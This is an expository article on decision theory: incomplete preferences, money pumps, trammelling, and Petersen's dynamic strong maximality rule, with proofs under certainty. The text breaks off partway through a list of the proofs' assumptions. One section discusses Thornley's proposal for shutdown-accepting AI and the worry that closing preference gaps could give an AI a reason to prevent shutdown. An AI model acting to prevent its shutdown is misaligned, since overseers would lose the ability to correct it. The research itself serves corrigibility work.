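# Formal limits on trammelling for dynamically strongly maximal agents under certainty

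## Preference gaps, money pumps and the worry about completion

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A standard argument in decision theory holds that a series of choices can leave such an agent with something worse than it could have had. A newer worry is that an agent careful enough to avoid this would have to fill in its missing preferences as it made its choices. This process is called trammelling. More exactly, trammelling is the shrinking, through repeated choice, of the set of options that the agent may permissibly take.

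Sami Petersen, an economist then at Oxford, addressed both points in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He proposed a rule called dynamic strong maximality (DSM), under which the agent follows an acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan outranked at an earlier point. He proved that an agent using DSM avoids money pumps, and argued that repeated choice closes only some of the gaps in its preferences. The proofs are simplest when the agent knows in advance every choice it will face and chance plays no part.

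### Telling a gap from indifference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an everyday example. Kay can take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month course in oil painting, and for her neither is better than the other. Adding a seventh day makes the holiday better, but still no better than the painting course. If Kay had been indifferent between the original options, the extra day should have made the holiday better than the course. Because it didn't, she has a preferential gap between them. This method of detecting a gap is called the small-improvement test.

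Call the six-day holiday A, the seven-day holiday A+ and the painting course B. Add a five-day holiday, A−, and suppose Kay cannot rank it against the course either. These four are prospects, meaning final outcomes that Kay may or may not be able to rank.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending the axioms of expected utility theory, defines the terms from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≿:

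- Kay strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- She is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold.
- She has a preferential gap between them (X ∥ Y) when neither holds.

The completeness axiom requires that at least one of X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X holds for every pair X, Y, so it rules out preference gaps. Kay has the preferences A+ ≻ A ≻ A−, but violates completeness for three pairs, since B ∥ A+, B ∥ A and B ∥ A−.

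The test assumes that Kay's preferences are transitive. Suppose that A ∼ B. Since A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, transitivity gives A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts her strict preference for A+ over A. So A+ ≻ B. But Kay does not prefer the seven-day holiday (A+) to the course (B), so she is not indifferent between A and B.

Transitivity is enough for the test to work in Kay's case, but without it the test can indicate a gap where there is none. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker is indifferent between a one-lump cup and a two-lump cup, and remains indifferent when the first cup is improved to three lumps, despite having no preference gaps. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees,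 Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this type do reveal incompleteness.

A gap need not survive every improvement. A whole summer at the beach, for example, might well beat the painting course. But the gap must survive some improvements, or some worsenings, which Gustafsson calls sourings. He points out that if we took an agent with complete preferences and relabelled each of its indifferences as a gap, changing nothing else, the agent would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a real gap is insensitive to at least some sourings, and the money pumps below rely on this insensitivity.

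Many people think preference gaps are common and reasonable. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann's remark that, of all the axioms of utility theory, completeness is "perhaps the most questionable". The arguments against gaps are mostly about what happens when an agent with gaps has to choose more than once.

### Two small decision trees

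A money pump is a series of choices that ends in a sure loss and that the agent's preferences either compel or allow. We can represent one with a decision tree, a finite diagram of the choices an agent may face, in order, with a prospect at each end point. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it may face from a given point on. Under certainty, the tree contains no chance events and the agent knows the whole tree, so each plan leads to exactly one prospect and the agent can compare plans by comparing their prospects.

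A money pump counts against an agent's rationality only if the agent could see the whole decision tree from the start. As Gustafsson says, losing out to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

The first tree is the single-souring money pump. Kay starts with a booking for the six-day holiday, A.

- At the first choice she keeps A, which ends the matter, or swaps it for B.
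- If she swapped, she then keeps B or swaps it for A−. Either way the tree ends.

She has three plans, which deliver A, B and A−. Suppose she judges each step as if it were the only choice she would ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. At the first step she has no preference between A and B, so she may swap. At the second she has no preference between B and A−, so she may swap again. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she now has five days at the beach when she could have had six by refusing the first swap.

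The *Dynamic Choice* entry includes a grimmer case with the same structure, from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Assume obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and may reasonably turn back when he reaches its foot. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged the trust between father and son. Staying at home is A, the sacrifice is B and turning back is A−.

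In the second tree, the single-sweetening money pump, the danger is a missed gain.

- At the first choice Kay takes A, which ends the matter, or moves on.
- If she moved on, she then chooses between A+ and B.

A myopic agent needs some way of valuing "moving on", since that branch leads to a further choice rather than a prospect. Suppose Kay treats it as if it were the painting course. She compares A with B, has no preference, and takes A, which gives her a six-day holiday even though a seven-day one was available.

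Neither tree forces Kay into the bad ending. She might have kept the course at the second step of the first tree, and the person making the offers would then have merely exchanged one booking for another. Gustafsson concludes that non-forcing money pumps like these are not a plausible way to extract money from people. But he does not think this excuses the agent, because somebody who makes both swaps has still paid for something that was free. He then constructs a tree with four choices in which, given some further assumptions, an agent with gaps has to take the loss. One of these assumptions is that options the agent has already passed up have no bearing on what it should choose now.

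It is nearly the standard view that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable in this way. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* starts from the assumption that incompleteness alone leaves agents open to money pumps. But *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses, which may be false, so their conclusions are not theorems. Myopic Kay's two bad results, for example, came from her preferences together with her habit of looking only one step ahead.

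### The claim that gaps must close

Suppose Kay looks at the whole tree. In the souring tree, she rules out the plan that leads to A− because she can have A, which is better. In the sweetening tree, she rules out A because A+ is available. The second step of the souring tree is harder. She has given up A, and only B and A− remain. She has no preference between them, but she has to turn down A− to avoid the loss. If she always does so, she will seem to prefer painting to five days at the beach to anybody who watches only that choice, as if one of her preference gaps had closed.

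A completion of Kay's preferences is a complete ranking that keeps all the preferences she has and fills in the gaps. There are seven, because the order A+ ≻ A ≻ A− is fixed and B can go at the top, at the bottom or in either space between, or tie with any of the three holidays. Reading her refusal of A− as a strict preference leaves five. Further choices could cut the number to one, after which Kay would be indistinguishable from somebody who had complete preferences all along.

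John Wentworth and David Lorell defend roughly this position in their 2023 essay *Why Not Subagents?*. They hold that an agent with incomplete preferences either plays dominated strategies, choosing one course of action when it prefers another available one, or comes to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen quotes their conclusion as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". If they are right, a capable agent loses its preference gaps over time.

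The proposed mechanism is a kind of bargaining. In the comments under Petersen's post, Wentworth pictures the agent as a committee of subagents, which prefers one option to another when switching would benefit some members and harm none. If one member prefers any holiday to the painting course and another prefers the course to any holiday, the committee has a preference gap. But the two can trade. The first gives way in situations where the course is especially good, and the second gives way where the holiday is. After enough of these bargains, the committee acts on something close to a single ranking. Wentworth thinks that an agent with no literal subagents would have the same reason to commit itself in the same way, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics of that step.

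When a reader of the post asked where the argument goes wrong, Petersen answered that Wentworth and Lorell assume a particular way of choosing without saying so. In his reconstruction, their agent looks only at the next step, represents any further choice by some default prospect, and leaves its own default only for something it strictly prefers. If Kay chose this way in a version of the sweetening tree where she holds A, may swap it for B, and may then swap B for A+, she would refuse the first swap because she does not prefer B to A. She would therefore never reach the seven-day holiday. People do seem to behave a bit like this. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, uses a theory of choice with incomplete preferences to help explain status quo maintenance, the tendency to stick with what one has.

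If Petersen's reconstruction is fair, the first half of the claim is true of agents with those two habits, but an agent that chooses differently might escape both halves. The bargaining argument does not obviously depend on the habits, however, so answering the charge of dominated strategies does not by itself answer the charge of completion. Petersen treats the second charge separately as the trammelling concern, which is that over a long or varied enough series of choices, an agent following his rule would come to behave like one with complete preferences.

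The question matters in practice because of Elliott Thornley's 2023 proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down. According to Petersen (2023), Thornley proved that an agent meeting fairly minimal criteria of rationality cannot be both capable and reliably willing to shut down when people want it to, and then avoided this result by giving up completeness. The proposal relies on preference gaps between courses of events that differ in when shutdown happens. These gaps are supposed to leave the agent with no reason to hasten or prevent shutdown. If repeated choice closed them, the agent could have such a reason again.

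### From forum post to journal article

Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* during a summer programme for alignment researchers and posted it in August 2023. He presented it at Oxford that November and gave a second Oxford talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, to the economics department on 16 February 2024 (Petersen 2024). The second talk's abstract lists three results. First, standard ways of choosing with incomplete preferences do not guarantee dynamic consistency (roughly, that the agent's later choices fit its earlier plans), even when the preferences contain no cycles. Second, another rule does guarantee it, with or without chance events and without assuming transitivity. Third, there is an upper bound on how far that rule can make the agent's behaviour look as if it came from a complete ranking.

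The journal version, "Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom", is a sixteen-page article that PhilPeople and Petersen's page list as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. Its project, as the abstract describes it, differs slightly from the talk's. Petersen now looks for the most permissive choice rule based on preferences, and he assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, as Kay's are.

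## The choice rule: dynamic strong maximality

DSM applies to plans in a decision tree, but Petersen builds it from a rule for single choices. Suppose first that Kay has to pick one option from a finite set S, with no further choices to follow. A choice rule determines which members of S she may pick, given her preferences.

Petersen starts from a rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require, and what the agent chooses. Somebody who takes a banana when an apple is available shows that her preferences permit the banana, but not that they rule out the apple.

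### Optimality and maximality

Two standard rules disagree about what Kay may do when she has a preferential gap.

- Optimality: x is permissible in S when x ≿ y for every y in S.
- Maximality: x is permissible in S when there is no y in S with y ≻ x.

If Kay can have the six-day holiday (A) or the seven-day one (A+), both rules allow only A+. If she can have A or the painting course (B), maximality allows both, but optimality allows neither, because neither is at least as preferred as the other. If she can have all three, maximality allows A+ and B, and optimality still allows nothing. Bradley rejects optimality on the grounds that an agent who can't compare two options should normally be permitted to take either.

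Optimality and maximality can differ only if preferences are incomplete. Every optimal option is maximal, because if x ≿ y, then y is not strictly preferred to x. Now suppose that x is maximal and preferences are complete. Then for any y in S, at least one of x ≿ y and y ≿ x holds. If only y ≿ x held, y would be strictly preferred to x, and x would not be maximal. So x ≿ y holds for every y in S, and x is optimal. If preferences are incomplete, it may be that neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x holds for some y, in which case x can be maximal without being optimal.

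### Strong maximality

Maximality gives sensible answers for Kay. Bradley thinks it goes wrong for some agents whose preferences are not transitive, and he argues that such preferences can be reasonable once we stop requiring completeness. His example is a teacher who knows three students' marks only as ranges.

| Student | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
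| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as on a par in a subject if their ranges overlap. Otherwise the student with the higher range is better at that subject. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is better at maths and on a par with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is better at one subject. The teacher leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because neither is clearly better at either subject. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann at least as high as Carol, since Ann ≻ Bob and Bob ∼ Carol. Bradley thinks she may draw this conclusion but isn't rationally required to.

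Now suppose she has one prize to give. Maximality allows her to give it to Ann or Carol, since she ranks nobody above either of them. It doesn't allow her to give it to Bob, because she ranks Ann above him, even though she thinks Bob and Carol are equally good. This violates Bradley's condition that if an agent is indifferent between two available options, either both should be permissible or neither should.

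His alternative, strong maximality, works by repeated elimination:

1. Discard every option to which the agent strictly prefers some other option in the set.
2. Discard every remaining option that the agent finds exactly as good as a discarded one.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

Whatever remains is permissible. Step 1 removes Bob and step 2 removes Carol, so the prize has to go to Ann. An option x is permissible if the set contains nothing that the agent strictly prefers to x or to any option connected to x by a chain of indifferences within the set.

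The example depends on which pair the teacher treats as tied. She could just as well treat Ann and Carol, who overlap in both subjects, as equal, and be unable to rank Bob and Carol, who have one win each. Transitivity would still fail, because Carol ∼ Ann and Ann ≻ Bob would require Carol ≻ Bob. But nobody would then tie with Bob, so the elimination would stop after step 1 and both rules would allow Ann and Carol. The case for strong maximality therefore depends on the particular pattern of preferences that Bradley describes, not just any failure of transitivity.

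Under strong maximality, whether a candidate is permissible also depends on the other candidates. If the teacher were choosing only between Ann and Carol, she could pick either. Adding Bob rules out Carol, even though the teacher can't pick Bob either. Carol would also be permissible if Bob were the only alternative. Bradley notes that his rule, unlike optimality and maximality, can allow an option in each of two sets but exclude it when the sets are combined.

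If preferences are transitive, maximality and strong maximality coincide, so none of this arises. Suppose strong maximality excludes x. Then the agent strictly prefers some y to some z, where z is either x itself or connected to x by a chain of indifferences. By transitivity, z ∼ x and therefore y ≻ x, so maximality excludes x too. Conversely, strong maximality excludes at step 1 anything that maximality excludes. Kay's preferences are transitive, so the two rules always agree for her. Petersen's journal article assumes transitivity, so they also agree for every agent it covers.

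### When the elimination leaves something

For some agents, the elimination removes every option. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, for example, chooses among three cups, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The elimination first removes the one-lump cup, because the drinker prefers three lumps. It then removes the two-lump cup, because it is as good as the one-lump cup, and finally the three-lump cup, because it is as good as the two-lump cup. Maximality would allow either the two-lump or the three-lump cup.

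The coffee drinker's problem is the cycle three lumps ≻ one lump ∼ two lumps ∼ three lumps. An agent is Suzumura consistent, a condition the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976, if its preferences contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. Formally, whenever x₁ ≿ x₂ ≿ … ≿ xₙ, it is not the case that xₙ ≻ x₁. This is weaker than transitivity, and the teacher satisfies it because no chain of preferences leads from Bob or Carol back up to Ann. It is stronger than a ban on cycles made up entirely of strict preferences, and the coffee drinker satisfies only that weaker ban. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* notes that the two conditions are equivalent if the agent, like Kay, is never indifferent between distinct options.

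Bradley proves that, for a finite set of alternatives, Suzumura consistency is both necessary and sufficient for strong maximality always to permit at least one option. It is necessary because, if the agent chooses from just the options in a cycle that violates it, every option is removed. The strict preference removes the option below it, and each option after that is removed because it is either worse than the one just removed or exactly as good. To show sufficiency, suppose every option in a finite set has been removed. Then for every option x, the agent strictly prefers another option either to x or to something connected to x by indifferences. We can move from x to that better option, then to the one that removed it, and so on. Since the set is finite, this path must eventually return to an option already on it, which makes a cycle containing a strict preference.

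Such cycles also expose an agent to a kind of money pump, described by Bossert and Suzumura (2009) in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. The agent accepts a series of swaps, each for something at least as good, and then pays to get back what it started with. The coffee drinker would swap three lumps for two, then two for one, and then pay to get the three-lump cup back. This assumes that an agent will accept a swap for something merely as good as what it has.

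Suzumura also proved that an agent is Suzumura consistent exactly when its preferences have at least one completion (a complete extension), as *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) reports. The teacher's preferences have exactly one, with Ann on top and Bob and Carol tied below her, while Kay's have seven.

Kay's preferences contain no cycles, but she could still end up with the five-day holiday (A−) in the souring tree. To avoid this, she needs a rule for choosing over time.

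### Adding a condition about the past

Under certainty, Kay can apply strong maximality to plans by comparing their prospects. At the first choice of the souring tree, this excludes the plan of swapping twice, which leads to A−, because she can keep A. Suppose she swaps once, intending to keep B, and then applies the same rule again. Only B and A− remain, and she has no preference between them, so the rule allows both. She may therefore swap again and complete the plan that the rule excluded when A was available.

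DSM deals with this by adding a condition about earlier points in the tree. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a plan is permissible at a given point when

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point, and
- (b) no other plan that satisfies (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

Condition (b) can be read in two ways, depending on what "more choiceworthy" means. The post's summary words the condition differently, requiring a plan that "wasn't previously strictly dominated by any other such plan". This suggests a dominance reading, on which one plan was more choiceworthy than another if the agent strictly preferred it. On the exclusion reading, one plan was more choiceworthy than another if strong maximality permitted the first but not the second.

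The two readings differ on whether Kay may take A− at the second choice of the souring tree. On the dominance reading, she may, because the only other available plan is to keep B, and she never preferred B to A−. She did prefer A, but A is no longer available, so it can't be the "other plan" in condition (b). On the exclusion reading, she has to keep B, because strong maximality allowed B and excluded A− at the first choice.

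Only the exclusion reading of condition (b) works. Under certainty and with stable preferences, the dominance reading makes the condition redundant, because if Kay preferred an available plan to A− earlier, she still prefers it now, and condition (a) already excludes A−. The dominance reading also conflicts with Petersen's result that an agent using DSM never comes to accept a plan that its past self would have rejected.

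We can now state the rule exactly. Let M(n) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal at point n. A plan p is permissible at n when p is in M(n) and there is no plan q in M(n), and no earlier point m, such that q was in M(m) and p was not. (At m, we count p as the plan of heading for n and then following p.)

Condition (b) never excludes every plan that passes condition (a). A strongly maximal plan remains strongly maximal when rivals are removed, so once a plan enters M it stays there for as long as it is available. Nothing outranked the plans in M(n) that entered earliest, so DSM allows them. A Suzumura consistent agent therefore always has a permissible plan.

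### The two trees, choice by choice

The table lists plans by the prospects they lead to.

| Choice | Available | Satisfy (a) | Satisfy (a) and (b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souring tree, first | A, B, A− | A, B | A, B |
| Souring tree, second | B, A− | B, A− | B |
| Sweetening tree, first | A, A+, B | A+, B | A+, B |
| Sweetening tree, second | A+, B | A+, B | A+, B |

In the souring tree, Kay may keep her six-day holiday or swap it for the course. If she swaps, she has to keep the course, so she ends up with A or B and avoids the loss. Condition (b) makes a difference only at the second choice.

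In the sweetening tree, she can't take A at the first choice, because a plan leading to A+ is available. Both permissible plans begin by moving on, so moving on is mandatory even though neither A+ nor B is. At the second choice she may take either A+ or B, since both were permissible at the start. She may move on intending to take the seven-day holiday and then settle on the course instead. Looking ahead is enough to secure the gain here, and condition (b) has no effect.

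Petersen describes condition (b) as a partial tie-breaking rule, and stresses that it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. That is true of Kay's last choice in the souring tree, where she has to turn down A− but doesn't prefer it to B. The condition also changes nothing for an agent with complete and transitive preferences. At any point, the plans such an agent finds permissible all lead to equally good prospects, so at every earlier point strong maximality either allowed all of them or excluded all of them.

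For agents with gaps, though, past options can change what DSM permits. If Kay had faced a choice between B and A− without ever having the option of A, she could have taken either. In Broome's story, DSM allows Abraham to stay at home, or to set out and sacrifice Isaac. Once he reaches the foot of the mountain, it no longer allows him to turn back. Critics dispute whether an option the agent has already passed up can bear on a present choice.

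### Two earlier rules

Before DSM, the debate over money pumps had produced other rules for agents with gaps in their preferences. Under the "myopic veto rule", which Thornley attributes to Wentworth and Lorell's essay, the agent turns down a swap if any of its subagents ranks the new option below the current one.

*Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If it holds mushroom, some member vetoes the swap for anchovy, even when the agent could then swap anchovy for pepperoni. Kay misses her seventh day in the same way. The veto rule protects her in the souring tree, because she refuses to give up A. But it also makes the outcome depend on what she starts with, because she never swaps the course for any of the holidays or a holiday for the course.

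Under Thornley's own policy, from *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the souring tree, Kay may swap A for B, but she may not then take A−, because she has turned down A and prefers it to A−. So she avoids the loss, and unlike the veto rule, the policy leaves her free to choose the course.

But the policy alone doesn't ensure that Kay gets A+ in the sweetening tree. At the first choice she hasn't turned anything down yet, so if she is myopic she may still take A. To avoid this, she also needs a forward-looking policy of not settling for an option if she will be able to get something she strictly prefers to it.

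Thornley combined the two policies in what he called the Caprice Rule. It excludes a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good on all the agent's rankings and better on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The rule handles both trees if Kay judges whole sequences from the start and keeps to her verdict. If she reapplies the rule at the souring tree's second choice, counting only the sequences still available, A− becomes permissible again, as it does under strong maximality without condition (b).

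DSM and the backward-looking policy also differ after a mistake. Suppose Kay turns down A+ by accident and must now choose between A and A−. She prefers A+ to both, so Thornley's policy, taken literally, forbids both of her remaining options. DSM requires her to take A, because condition (a) excludes A− and condition (b) compares A only with plans that are still available, none of which outranked it.

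## Why the rule avoids money pumps when the future is known

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two ways an agent can be safe from money pumps. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss through a series of choices. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. Every opportunistic agent is unexploitable, because an agent that never accepts a sure loss can't be compelled to accept one. But an unexploitable agent may not be opportunistic. In the souring tree, nothing compels myopic Kay to swap her six-day holiday (A) for the painting course (B) and then for the five-day holiday (A−), but she may do so.

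### What a myopic agent is already safe from

Petersen's Proposition 1 concerns an agent that looks only one step ahead and applies strong maximality at each step. Under certainty, nobody can force this agent into a sure loss if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent starting with x₀ must swap it for x₁, then x₁ for x₂, and so on up to xₙ, where x₀ ≻ xₙ. If the only choice at each step is between keeping xᵢ and taking xᵢ₊₁, strong maximality requires the swap only when xᵢ₊₁ ≻ xᵢ. So xₙ ≻ … ≻ x₁ ≻ x₀. Together with x₀ ≻ xₙ, this forms a cycle of strict preferences, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

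The argument also works if the agent has other offers at some step. If xᵢ₊₁ is mandatory, the rule has eliminated every other option, including xᵢ. So the agent strictly prefers some option to xᵢ, or to something connected to xᵢ by indifferences. If the rule eliminated that option too, we can repeat the reasoning, and we must eventually reach xᵢ₊₁, the only option left. This gives a chain of weak preferences from xᵢ₊₁ down to xᵢ that includes a strict preference, and joining the chains produces the same contradiction.

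Every step of the proof requires the swap to be mandatory. Kay's first swap in the souring tree is optional, because strong maximality allows both A and B. She doesn't prefer B to A, so the chain of preferences breaks there and no cycle forms. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't cover money pumps that involve a preferential gap.

It also doesn't cover missed gains. Suppose somebody with complete preferences holds A, and could swap it for A− and then swap A− for the seven-day holiday, A+. If she looks only one step ahead, she has to refuse the first swap because A− is worse than A, so she misses the gain from A to A+. An agent has to plan ahead to be opportunistic, whether or not its preferences are complete.

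### Three ways of planning ahead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the main approaches with the story of Ulysses and the sirens. Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail past the island unrestrained and later choose between continuing home and staying with the sirens forever. Before he leaves, he would most like to hear the sirens unrestrained and then go home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay.

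- A naive chooser treats every path through the tree as open and sets off on the one it likes best. Naive Ulysses sails unrestrained, meaning to go home, and ends up on the island.
- A sophisticated chooser works backwards from what it expects to want at later choices. Sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast.
- A resolute chooser picks its favourite plan on the assumption that it will carry the plan out, and then does so. Resolute Ulysses sails past unrestrained and goes home.

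The encyclopedia uses "naive" and "myopic" for the same approach, but Petersen distinguishes them. His naive agent looks at the whole tree, picks a plan and may reconsider at every later choice, while his myopic agent sees only the next step.

The idea of resolute choice comes from Edward McClennen, but Petersen follows David Gauthier's account, in which the agent keeps to its plan even if it has come to prefer something else. Agents with gaps in their preferences may need less resolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, Michael Bratman holds that agents are under a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. On this view, Abraham would have reason to carry on once he had set out.

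Petersen treats the three approaches separately because decision theorists haven't settled on one. Ulysses fares differently under each because his preferences change when he hears the sirens. Petersen's proofs assume that preferences stay the same, which removes most of the difference between the approaches under certainty.

### What happens when options come and go

As an agent moves through a decision tree, it loses options. Bradley discusses two conditions on how a choice rule should treat the options that remain, or the original options when others are added.

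**Set contraction.** If x is permissible in a set, it remains permissible when we remove other options.

**Set expansion** is the condition that if x and y are both permissible in a set of options, and y remains permissible when we add more options, then x remains permissible too.

Kay's choices satisfy set contraction. She may choose B from A, A+ and B, and she may still choose it if A or A+ is removed. Strong maximality satisfies the condition for any preferences, because removing options can't create a new reason to exclude one that remains.

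Her choices violate set expansion. She may take either A or B when they are the only options, but if we add A+, she may still take B but not A. Bradley gives an example with this structure and thinks the violation is appropriate, since the new option is better than one of the old ones and isn't comparable with the other. An agent with complete and transitive preferences never violates set expansion, because it is indifferent between any two permissible options, so anything better than one is better than both.

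These conditions explain why ordinary strong maximality protects Kay only at the start of the souring tree. Set contraction ensures that a plan she may adopt now will stay strongly maximal for as long as it is available. But earlier nodes have more options, and adding A rules out A− but not B. If set expansion held, this couldn't happen, and Kay could judge each choice by the options still available. DSM's condition (b) compensates for the failure of set expansion by excluding a plan if another available one outranked it earlier.

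### The consistency theorem

Proposition 2 states that, for a naive agent using DSM under certainty, a plan is permissible now exactly when its continuation is permissible later. This holds as long as the agent has followed permissible plans so far.

Under certainty, each plan leads to a single end point, so we can talk about end points instead of plans. Let r be the first choice in the tree, and let M(r) be the set of end points that are strongly maximal among all the end points in the tree. This set isn't empty, because the tree is finite and the agent is Suzumura consistent. If the agent has reached a point n from which it can still get to at least one member of M(r), DSM permits exactly those members of M(r) that it can reach from n.

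1. Let x be a member of M(r) that the agent can reach from n. Between r and n the agent has only lost options, so by set contraction x has been strongly maximal all the way, and still is at n. It therefore satisfies condition (a). It also satisfies condition (b), because a plan can outrank x at an earlier point only if strong maximality excluded x there.
2. Let y be an end point that the agent can reach from n but that isn't in M(r). If y isn't strongly maximal at n, it fails condition (a). If it is, compare it with x. Both are strongly maximal at n, but at r the rule allowed x and excluded y. So y fails condition (b).

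The same reasoning applies at any later point n′ from which the agent can still reach a member of M(r). An end point reachable from n′ is permissible at n exactly when it belongs to M(r), and the same is true at n′. This proves the proposition.

Petersen derives Corollary 1 from it: a naive agent using DSM can reach all the strongly maximal end points and no others. At every choice the agent heads for some member of M(r), so at least one member is always within reach. When the agent arrives at an end point, only that point is still within reach, so it must be a member. Conversely, every member of M(r) is permissible at each point on the way to it, so the agent may reach it. Opportunism follows, because the tree contains nothing the agent strictly prefers to a member of M(r).

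The agent doesn't have to commit to one plan. Suppose Kay first chooses between A and moving on, then between B and moving on again, and finally between A+ and A−. The strongly maximal end points are A+ and B.

- At the first choice she has to move on.
- At the second she may stop at the painting course or continue, whatever she intended when she set out.
- If she continues, she has to take the seven-day holiday.

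She can change her mind between the course and the longer holiday without any risk of ending up with A or A−.

If preferences are transitive, no opportunistic rule can allow more end points than DSM does. Every end point that DSM rules out is worse than another in the tree, so a rule that allowed it would let the agent pass up a sure gain.

Petersen calls Proposition 2 unsurprising, and the proof supports this. Under certainty, DSM amounts to sorting the end points once, at the start, and then going to any that passed. Condition (b) makes the original sorting binding later. Someone who thinks that A should not influence Kay once she has given it up can accept every step of the proof and still reject the rule.

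### Reasoning backwards from the end

A sophisticated agent usually plans by backward induction. It starts with the last choices in the tree, works out what it would do there, and moves back one choice at a time. This method gets stuck if the agent has no single favourite at a later choice, since what it should do earlier depends on what it will do later. In 1995, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a way round this called splitting. The agent solves the tree once for each option it might take at the later choice, assuming each time that it will take that option. It then compares the solutions and picks its favourite.

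Splitting works for Kay in the souring tree. If she assumes she would keep B at the second choice, she may keep A or go for B. If she assumes she would swap B for A−, she should keep A. So the solutions to compare are A and B, and she may plan for either. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* quotes Rabinowicz's idea that such an agent follows its plan unless it has "a positive reason for deviation". If Kay has planned for B, she has no such reason at the second choice, because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

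The method finds a good plan for any agent with transitive preferences. By set contraction, an end point that is strongly maximal in the whole tree survives every comparison as the method works backward, so it is among the solutions. Any solution worse than some end point in the tree is also worse than a strongly maximal one, so the final comparison eliminates it.

Petersen doesn't assume transitivity, however, and according to his Proposition 4, strong maximality with backward induction and splitting does not guarantee opportunism for Suzumura consistent agents. He gives two reasons: strong maximality violates set expansion, and backward induction compares options only locally. Bradley's example of a teacher who ranks students by whether their ranges of marks overlap can show how the two combine. Suppose she has three new students.

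| Student | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | 80–90 | 65–85 |
| Emil | 60–70 | 80–90 |
| Fay | 65–85 | 60–70 |

The teacher ranks Dora above Emil because Dora is better at maths and their ranges in English overlap. She ranks Emil above Fay because Emil is better at English and their ranges in maths overlap. Dora and Fay overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. The teacher's preferences aren't transitive, but they are Suzumura consistent.

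Suppose she first decides whether to give a prize to Fay. If she does, she has no further choice to make. If she doesn't, she then chooses between Dora and Emil. Reasoning by backward induction, she predicts that she would choose Dora at the second step, so she drops Emil and compares Fay with Dora at the first. She has no preference between them, so she may give the prize to Fay, even though she could have given it to Emil, whom she ranks above Fay.

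Strong maximality applied to all three students allows only Dora. If the choice were just between Dora and Fay, it would allow either, so adding Emil rules out Fay. This violates set expansion, and backward induction misses it because Emil is already gone when Fay is compared. There is some room to doubt how bad the result is, since the teacher would have chosen Dora over Emil anyway and doesn't rank Dora above Fay. By Petersen's definition, though, the teacher has passed up a sure gain, because a plan with a better result was available from the start.

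The example contains no ties, so ordinary maximality fails in the same way. DSM repairs the failure, according to Proposition 5, which states that under certainty a Suzumura consistent agent using DSM with backward induction and splitting reaches a strongly maximal end point. For this to hold for the teacher, she must apply DSM to every plan available in the tree from a given point, including those she would later drop. If she compared Fay only with Dora at the first choice, condition (b) couldn't exclude Fay, because there is no earlier point to look back to. Condition (a) excludes Fay once she is compared with Emil as well.

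The general argument uses the result behind Proposition 2. Each member of M(r) is permissible at every choice leading to it, so backward reasoning never eliminates it. At the first choice, DSM permits only members of M(r), which eliminates anything else left from the later stages. This leaves exactly M(r), as for the naive agent.

A resolute agent picks a plan leading to a member of M(r) and carries it out, so it reaches a strongly maximal end point by construction. Under certainty and with stable preferences, it never has to act against its preferences, because set contraction ensures that no end point still available is better than the one it is heading for. Unlike the naive agent, it doesn't switch between permissible plans on the way.

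### What the proofs assume

The results for agents that plan ahead depend on Suzumura consistency and on several assumptions about the tree and how the agent moves through it.

- **The tree is finite.** If Kay could choose a holiday of any length and always preferred one more day, every holiday would be worse than another. With no other options in the tree, M(r) would be empty.
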